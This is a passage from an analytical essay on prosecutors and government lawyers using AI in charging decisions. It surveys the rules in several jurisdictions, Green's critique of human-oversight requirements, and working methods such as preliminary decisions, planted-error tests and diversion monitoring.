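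Another approach is to divide questions by how much discretion they involve. Jotwell's review gives the example of football, where video evidence generally settles whether a goal was scored. The referee uses it only as guidance when deciding whether a foul deserves a penalty or a sending-off, a decision in which fairness matters as well as the rule. In the carer's case, software could check that the elements of theft are present and that no time limit has expired, and a lawyer would apply the public-interest test.

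This suits her case much better, because a person answers the question that decides it. But the boundary is hard to enforce. The Albuquerque prosecutor's choice between two charges involved a judgment about proportionality as well as proof, though it looked like a question of proof alone. And Huq observes that officials who apply an open standard to thousands of cases tend to develop fixed sub-rules. An office could come to treat first-time shop theft as routine and start leaving it to the machine without announcing the change.

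A third possibility is to let AI suggest leniency but never severity. This would prevent a model that leans towards prosecution from pushing a lawyer into charging someone. The tool might propose an informal resolution if the carer's file mentioned her brother, and would otherwise make no suggestion.

However, lawyers would soon begin to treat the absence of a suggestion as a recommendation to charge. If the tool suggested leniency in 150 of every 1,000 files, lawyers would learn that it had found no reason for leniency in the other 850. The carer's file would be among those 850 only because it contained little information.

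Leniency can also harm other people. Huq criticises one-sided review for treating it as harmless to spare someone wrongly. A woman whose former partner has threatened her may be seriously harmed if a tired prosecutor accepts a suggestion to treat that partner leniently. In a dispute over which parent should care for a child, it isn't clear which outcome is lenient. The approach works best in a place like Cook County, where most people would otherwise get no review and a prosecutor reads every case before dropping it.

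The remaining option is to divide the work by task. AI could search recordings, check dates, transcribe interviews and list what is missing from the file, while the lawyer would choose the outcome and write the reasons. For the carer's file, a current model's list would probably include whether anyone depends on her, what a conviction would do to her job, and why she took food. A lawyer who then rang her or her solicitor would learn about the brother before forming a view. This option fits her case best because her file lacks information rather than advice.

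This approach has drawbacks. A tool that searches and summarises still influences what the lawyer notices. The office would also give up a second opinion that might have restrained a harsh or careless prosecutor, and it couldn't easily stop anyone from asking a general-purpose assistant what to do. At ten minutes per case, following up the questions for 1,000 small thefts would take about 167 hours, or more than four weeks of one person's full-time work.

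## Rules and working methods meant to keep the decision human

An office that uses software for searches but leaves decisions to its lawyers still has to maintain that division when the lawyers are busy. Governments and professional bodies have written rules for this, and nearly all of the rules require a person somewhere in the process. The rules differ on how much of the decision that person must make without AI.

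### What prosecutors may not do with AI

Finland has one of the strictest rules. Its prosecution service prohibits prosecutors from using AI to draft official decisions and from giving AI any confidential material, according to the CCPE. The drafting ban might not cover an internal charging memo, since a memo isn't the official decision, but the confidentiality rule would prevent a prosecutor from using AI to write one because the model would need the case file. That protection could disappear if the service installed a model secure enough for confidential files and relaxed the rule.

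Other countries allow more use of AI. Slovenian prosecutors may use automated processing in a decision that affects someone's rights, as long as a prosecutor makes the final decision. Germany's constitution requires a human to make prosecutorial decisions, and investigators who use AI have to say so in the case file. Danish prosecutors may use generally available tools to plan strategy and predict how a case will end, but not to make their decisions or to make them more consistent. The Danish limit may be hard to maintain, because a prosecutor who asks a model how fifty shop thefts will end will learn the usual outcome and may well start to follow it.

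These rules settle who decides, but not how carefully.

The Justice Studies Center of the Americas, a regional body that works on justice reform, has published guidelines titled *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution* (Pizarro Zúñiga, 2026). They would ban AI from fully automating any decision that the law assigns to prosecutors, such as charging someone or negotiating an alternative to trial. They would allow AI to support a decision to charge someone, or to drop a case for lack of public interest, but would classify this use as high-risk. The same rule would apply to tools that summarise information for prosecutors to build a case on.

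Pizarro Zúñiga doubts that nominal review protects anyone in offices with heavy caseloads, and notes that support staff already make many decisions that legally belong to a prosecutor. A clerk's review might therefore satisfy a rule that requires only "a human". The guidelines, which are not binding on prosecutors, recommend that offices log the system's input, the model version, the output, the reviewer's actions and the office's decision.

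### Italy's reservation for magistrates

Italy's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* took effect on 10 October 2025. Article 15 reserves for the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. According to the Ordine degli Avvocati di Sondrio, a local bar association, AI may help with organisation and ancillary administrative work, and trials of AI need authorisation from the justice ministry until the EU's AI Act fully applies.

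In Italian, *magistrato* covers prosecutors as well as judges, so the rule reserving decisions to magistrates should bind both. It does not cover a lawyer who defends a ministry in court, but other articles let lawyers and public administrations use AI only to support human work.

This reserves more for humans than Slovenia's rule does, because it covers assessing the evidence as well as making the final decision. It is less clear whether it protects mercy, because Italian prosecutors have a duty to prosecute and so probably exercise much of their discretion when they assess evidence. In July 2026 the council that governs Italian magistrates opened the way to testing AI on case documents, and tried to separate reconstructing what a file contains from evaluating it. The carer's case shows how hard that separation is, because a tool that reconstructs the theft but leaves out her remark about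 getting home to her brother has arguably already evaluated the remark.

### The EU AI Act's odd gap

The EU's AI Act imposes duties based on an AI system's intended purpose. Annex III lists the high-risk purposes, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain who falls under each entry.

Prosecutors generally fall under law enforcement, where the listed high-risk uses are polygraphs, profiling, and assessing the reliability of evidence or a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim. A tool that scores a suspect's risk of reoffending to decide on diversion would be high-risk. Advice on whether to charge someone isn't on the list. A regulator might still cover a charging tool under the profiling entry, since the tool would use personal data to evaluate the suspect, but the Commission's examples under that entry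 are mostly about finding suspects or monitoring people online.

Another entry covers AI that helps a "judicial authority" to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Preparing a charging memo fits that description well, but whether prosecutors are a judicial authority depends on how independent they are and what they use the system for. The European Commission points to rulings on European arrest warrants, in which the EU's Court of Justice refused that status to prosecutors' offices in Lübeck and Zwickau because the executive might influence their decisions. The same charging tool could therefore be high-risk when used by independent prosecutors but not when used by prosecutors whom a minister can influence, which is nearly the opposite of what a sensible legislator would want.

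Lawyers who represent a ministry in court also fall outside the judicial entry, because they act for a party. The Act may still cover their work by subject, since its list includes AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits and AI that helps examine asylum, visa and residence applications. The list probably has no entry for a housing authority's lawyer deciding whether to evict a tenant.

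Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's high-risk classification under the EU AI Act. A supplier also can't avoid this classification by splitting the system into modules that look harmless separately but jointly influence the decision. Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The office using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no minimum for how many of the system's errors they must catch.

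None of this applies to prosecutors yet. The high-risk duties for Annex III were due to apply in August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) and the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For such systems, public authorities instead have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. An office that installs a high-risk tool in November 2027 may therefore have almost three years before the duties apply. The European Commission could also change its reading, which it published in May 2026 as a draft for consultation.

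### American rules

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office tells federal agencies how to handle "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train the staff who operate them, provide human oversight, and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum applies to federal prosecutors and agency counsel, but not to the state and county offices that bring most American prosecutions.

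Much depends on how "principal basis" is interpreted. A federal prosecutor who reads a model's memo alongside the file can say that the file was the principal basis for the decision, and may sincerely believe it, whether or not it is true.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies its model rules of conduct to generative AI. It covers all lawyers, including prosecutors and civil government lawyers. It is advisory, and each state decides what binds its own lawyers. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand the tools they use, protect confidential information and check the output as closely as the task requires. They may not leave work that calls for a lawyer's personal judgment to AI alone. Managers must set clear policies and train their staff, which Madison Maxwell said the Nevada County office failed to do.

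The opinion's reliance on the client as a safeguard fits government badly. Lawyers must sometimes tell clients about their use of AI or get their consent, but a prosecutor has no ordinary client who could object. The suspect has the most reason to object, but the prosecutor owes the suspect no such explanation.

| Rule | What it demands | Prosecutors | Civil government lawyers | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
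| Finnish prosecution service | No AI drafting of official decisions | Yes | No | No |
| Slovenian prosecution law | A prosecutor takes the final decision | Yes | No | No |
| Justice Studies Center guidelines (advisory) | No full automation; logs and real review | Yes | No | No |
| Italy's Law 132, Article 15 | Magistrates assess facts and decide | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Oversight of listed uses | For some uses | For some subjects | Yes |
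| US federal memorandum | Testing, oversight and appeals for high-impact AI | Federal only | Federal only | No |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 (advisory) | Verification; personal judgment stays with the lawyer | Yes | Yes | No |

### Green's objection to human oversight

Nearly every measure in that table relies on a person noticing what is wrong with AI output. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies, 23 of them laws or bills, and concluded that they assume people can do this when most cannot.

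Some of the policies restrict only decisions that are solely automated, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having an official approve the system's output without reviewing it. Others protect the official's freedom to override the system, but people often reject good advice and accept bad advice. The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it, and Green finds that the usual measures, such as explanations, training and explicit instructions to verify, are mostly ineffective.

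In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score made judges, law students and laypeople give risk more weight relative to other factors, even if they didn't follow the score. An AI-drafted charging memo that spends four paragraphs on proof and deterrence and one line on hardship could similarly shift a lawyer's attention away from hardship, even if the lawyer rejects the memo's conclusion.

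Green then argues that oversight rules do harm, because they make people comfortable with tools they would otherwise refuse. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and biases in a risk score called COMPAS, but allowed its use at sentencing because judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it can change a sentence, and the court's worries still apply whenever it can.

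Oversight also shifts blame from the people who buy a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigators. The people who bought the system had a better chance to prevent that arrest than the detective did.

### Justify the tool first

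Green's alternative requires the agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it. The agency first writes a public report on whether an algorithm should have any role in the decision and, if people will work with it, what experiments show that they can oversee it and that decisions improve. Researchers would start with laypeople in a laboratory, because that is quick and harmless, and then test the officials who would use the tool. The public or an elected body must then approve the report before the agency may go ahead. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can use only after the city council has discussed and approved it.

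The size of the algorithm's role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how strong the evidence is that the algorithm is reliable. A proven tool could do most of the work on decisions that need little discretion. An unproven tool would have no part in the public-interest test, and even a proven one would need research showing that it helps there.

The evidence on human oversight is more encouraging than Green's summary suggests, at least for some tasks. Call workers in Allegheny County noticed many wrong risk scores, and law students working with an AI assistant checked debt judgments better than the students or the assistant did alone. Green was also writing mainly about predictive scores, before most lawyers had access to a language model. Green calls the upper limit of human oversight an open question.

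The proposal is especially hard to apply to discretionary decisions, because an experiment can show that a tool improves decisions only if somebody can recognise a better one. Green mentions accuracy and fairness as common standards, but an office can't use either to judge whether sparing the carer was an improvement. It could instead test for things most lawyers would accept, such as whether prosecutors find the brother more often, and whether their decision changes when they do.

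Approval by an elected body gives a tool democratic legitimacy but does not necessarily make it merciful, since a council might approve a harsh one. The procedure also starts only when an agency decides to adopt a tool, and the agency has made no such decision when a prosecutor opens the Copilot that came with the office's word processor.

A final objection is that the burden falls on new tools and not on the existing process, which may be worse. An office that sends misdemeanour cases to court without any prosecutor reading them would have to write a report before using a tool to flag weak ones, but not to continue as it is. Green answers that rejecting an algorithm doesn't mean doing nothing, because agencies can reform in other ways. That is true, but many agencies haven't done so. The demand for evidence still seems right, and it applies to reviewers as much as to tools. But the evidence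 doesn't support a general conclusion that people can't oversee AI.

American agencies now have a voluntary procedure that resembles part of Green's first stage. In March 2026, a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organisation, released a framework to guide agencies in deciding whether to buy and use an AI tool. Three case studies followed in September. *Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026) introduces them. They work through hypothetical uses of AI to write police reports, help public defenders, and classify people in state prisons.

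None of the task force's hypothetical cases concerns a prosecutor. The one on police reports comes closest, since prosecutors rely on those reports to make decisions. The task force says an agency's choice about a tool should depend partly on its capacity for oversight, along with the tool's purpose, the data and the people affected. Whether an office can oversee a tool is a useful question where a lawyer has four minutes per file. But because the cases are hypothetical, they show how to reason about a tool without providing evidence that agencies choose better when they reason this way.

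### A view on record before the AI's

Some offices will use AI recommendations despite criticism. Several working methods might keep their lawyers thinking, and the best-supported one changes only when the lawyer sees the AI's memo. The lawyer first reads the file, chooses an outcome, and writes a sentence or two of reasons and a list of what is missing. The software locks that entry before showing the memo. The lawyer then makes a final decision and explains any change.

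Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision first. One, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, found that designs of this sort reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants liked the most effective designs least. The participants were ordinary people doing tasks with right answers, so the finding may not carry over to decisions about mercy. Deciding first does address anchoring directly, because a draft can't anchor a lawyer who hasn't seen it.

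The locked entries also let an office measure how the AI changes its lawyers' decisions. In an invented example, lawyers reading 1,000 files decide to drop 140 before seeing the memos. After reading the memos, they change 55 of those drops to charges and 10 charges to drops, leaving 95 drops. The AI has shifted their decisions towards prosecution far more often than away from it. An override rate would not show this, because it counts only the decisions that went against the AI.

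Typing the entry might take two minutes, or 33 hours for 1,000 files. Reading the file first takes longer. If that takes 15 minutes and reviewing a memo takes four, the office loses about 183 hours of the time the tool was meant to save. A manager will notice, and the method can then easily become a formality, with lawyers typing "charge, evidence strong" and clicking through to the memo. Entries that take eight seconds, or that never differ from the final decision, would be signs of this.

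### Hiding one fact: race-blind charging

California already requires its prosecutors to make charging decisions twice, though the aim is to reduce racial bias rather than reliance on AI. Under a law passed in 2022 and in effect since January 2025, prosecutors first evaluate a case from a police report with the race of the people involved removed. Software can do this redaction, which must also cover clues to race such as names, hair colour and neighbourhoods. Prosecutors then review the full report and all the evidence. If the second review changes the decision on whether to charge, the office must record why. Offices may exclude some kinds of case, such as homicide and domestic violence.

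A redaction tool is designed to hide one fact that by law should not count, and it recommends nothing. The usual worry about AI is different: a summary may leave out a fact by accident, such as the existence of the carer's brother.

Alex Chohlas-Wood and colleagues built such a tool and tested it in a large American district attorney's office. They reported in 2021 that readers found it hard to guess a suspect's race from the redacted reports, and that charging rates hardly changed. The researchers had expected rates to stay about the same because they had found little sign of unequal treatment in the office's earlier charging decisions. The trial shows that software can hide race while leaving a usable report, but not how much the method would help in an office that does treat suspects differently by race.

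Redaction can also remove relevant information. If a man punches a stranger who has just shouted a racial insult, blacking out the insult makes the punch look unprovoked. The second review should correct this, but it also allows prejudice back into the decision. A prosecutor who pays little attention to the redacted version and decides from the full one follows the procedure without getting its benefit. The recorded changes are the best check, especially if prosecutors cite "further evidence" much more often for one group of suspects than for another.

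Blacking out information in case files can't simply be extended from race to hardship. Race should almost never affect a charging decision, so hiding it removes little that a lawyer needs. But poverty, illness and family may properly affect the decision, and a lawyer can't weigh them if the software has hidden them.

### Reasons that belong to one case

An office can ask lawyers to give separate reasons on the evidence and on the public interest, so that strong evidence doesn't settle the public-interest question by default. The public-interest part would name at least one fact about the particular suspect or victim, give its source, and state what new fact would change the outcome. If the file contains nothing about a carer's home life, for example, a lawyer who has to give a source will notice the gap and may call someone to find out.

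The evidence for two-part reasons is indirect, because the experiments that link accountability to less automation bias didn't test them on prosecutors. At three minutes a file, 1,000 files would take 50 hours, plus time for the phone calls.

A language model can write plausible reasons in seconds, so requiring written reasons is the easiest of these methods to satisfy without exercising judgment. A supervisor could check for this by taking ten sets of reasons, removing the names and offences, and asking a colleague to match them to the ten files. Guessing would get about one right on average. If the colleague can't do much better than that, the reasons are too generic, whether a person or a model wrote them.

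### An opponent on request

After writing down a view, the lawyer can ask a model to argue against it. In the carer's case, a lawyer inclined to charge would ask for the strongest argument against charging and for any questions the file leaves unanswered. The lawyer then answers each point or finds the information needed to answer it.

An AI tool's questions are probably more useful to the lawyer than its arguments. "Does anyone depend on her?" prompts the lawyer to check with the solicitor, while a paragraph on proportionality mostly prompts a written reply. Green suggests more testing of tools that support a decision without recommending one. The European Commission would exempt some tools of this kind from the high-risk duties when they are used in court. Its example is AI that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and points out factual questions the draft hasn't addressed,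 so long as it doesn't suggest the answers.

We don't yet know how well this works for charging decisions. The Minnesota trial found mixed results for AI revision, which is a reason for caution about letting the model rewrite anything. A model biased towards prosecution may also argue more strongly against a lawyer who wants to spare someone than against one who wants to charge. An office could check this by having the model argue both sides of the same 50 old cases, then asking lawyers to rate the arguments without telling them which view the author held.

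At five minutes per file, the exchange takes about 83 hours for 1,000 files. It becomes a formality when the objections are always the same, because lawyers are likely to stop reading repeated points, such as a reminder to consider deterrence.

### Planted errors

The break-even calculation for reviewers depends on the share of the tool's errors they correct, which most offices don't know. An office can measure it by planting errors in memos about closed cases. A small panel writes the memos in the style of the AI tool and agrees on what is wrong with each one. Some contain a false statement, and others leave out something in the file, such as the transcript in which the carer begs to get home. The office puts the memos in the ordinary queue and removes them before they can affect a real person. The correction rate is the number of planted errors that reviewers fix, divided by the number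 planted.

Airports test baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of real bags. The faulty risk scores in Allegheny County accidentally created a similar test, and researchers learned more from it than from most deliberate experiments.

The test needs a fairly large number of planted errors. If reviewers fix 26 of 40, or 65 percent, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 80 percent because of chance alone. An office could use that result to rule out that reviewers are catching almost nothing, but not to determine whether it has passed a break-even point of 67 percent. With 200 planted errors, the range narrows to roughly 58 to 72 percent, but a small county office could reach that number only by pooling results with its neighbours. Reviewing 40 memos at 15 minutes each takes ten hours, and preparing them takes perhaps 20 more.

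Staff may resent being tested in secret, so an office should announce the practice and keep individual scores out of appraisals. The tests achieve little if the panel plants only invented citations, which a database search will find. They also can't measure the most important failure in the carer's case, which is not noticing that a fact is missing from the file, though an office can record whether the lawyer asked for more information.

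### Counting overrides and diversions

Offices can also monitor decisions in aggregate. Green recommends that agencies track how staff respond to an algorithm after adoption, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities, because the way staff use it changes over time. A prosecutor's office would track how often lawyers depart from the recommendation, in which direction, and for whom, as well as how many people go to diversion.

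The rate at which lawyers override an AI tool's recommendations is more useful as a warning sign than as a target. Some regulators have warned that when officials almost always agree with a system, their decisions may count as solely automated. If an office responds by requiring overrides in 10 percent of files, lawyers will override some recommendations that were right. But if a lawyer has followed the tool in 600 files without exception, the office has reason to talk with them about how they are using it.

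Diversion rates mean more but are harder to interpret, because the police may have started sending different cases. The cleanest comparison is to withhold the AI's output from a random sample of files. Suppose an office has 5,000 suitable files and sends 500 to lawyers without any AI output. Lawyers divert 31 percent of suspects without the AI and 24 percent with it. The margin of error on this seven-point gap is about four points, so the AI is very probably making the office harsher. With 1,000 files and 100 sent without AI output, the margin would be nearly ten points, and the same gap could be due to chance.

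Counting outcomes takes little work if the case system records them properly, and an analyst might need a few days each quarter. It becomes a formality when the figures go into a report but nobody has the authority to change the tool's instructions in response. Information alone was not enough at Human Services in Australia, which had plenty of it about its wrong debts.

### Keeping AI out

The lawyers who handle the files in the random sample also keep practising their own judgment. An office could go further and bar AI from whole classes of decision, as Finland does with drafting, or turn off AI-proposed outcomes whenever the public interest is the only question left.

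It is hard to know whether such bans lead to better decisions. If an unaided decision takes 11 minutes longer, a ban adds about 92 hours of work over 500 files. The bigger risk is that lawyers under pressure ignore the ban and replace logged AI advice with unlogged advice from whatever assistant is open on their screen. Removing the recommendation feature from the office's own software helps a little. Cutting caseloads until lawyers have time to read each file would help more, but no rule on AI can require that.
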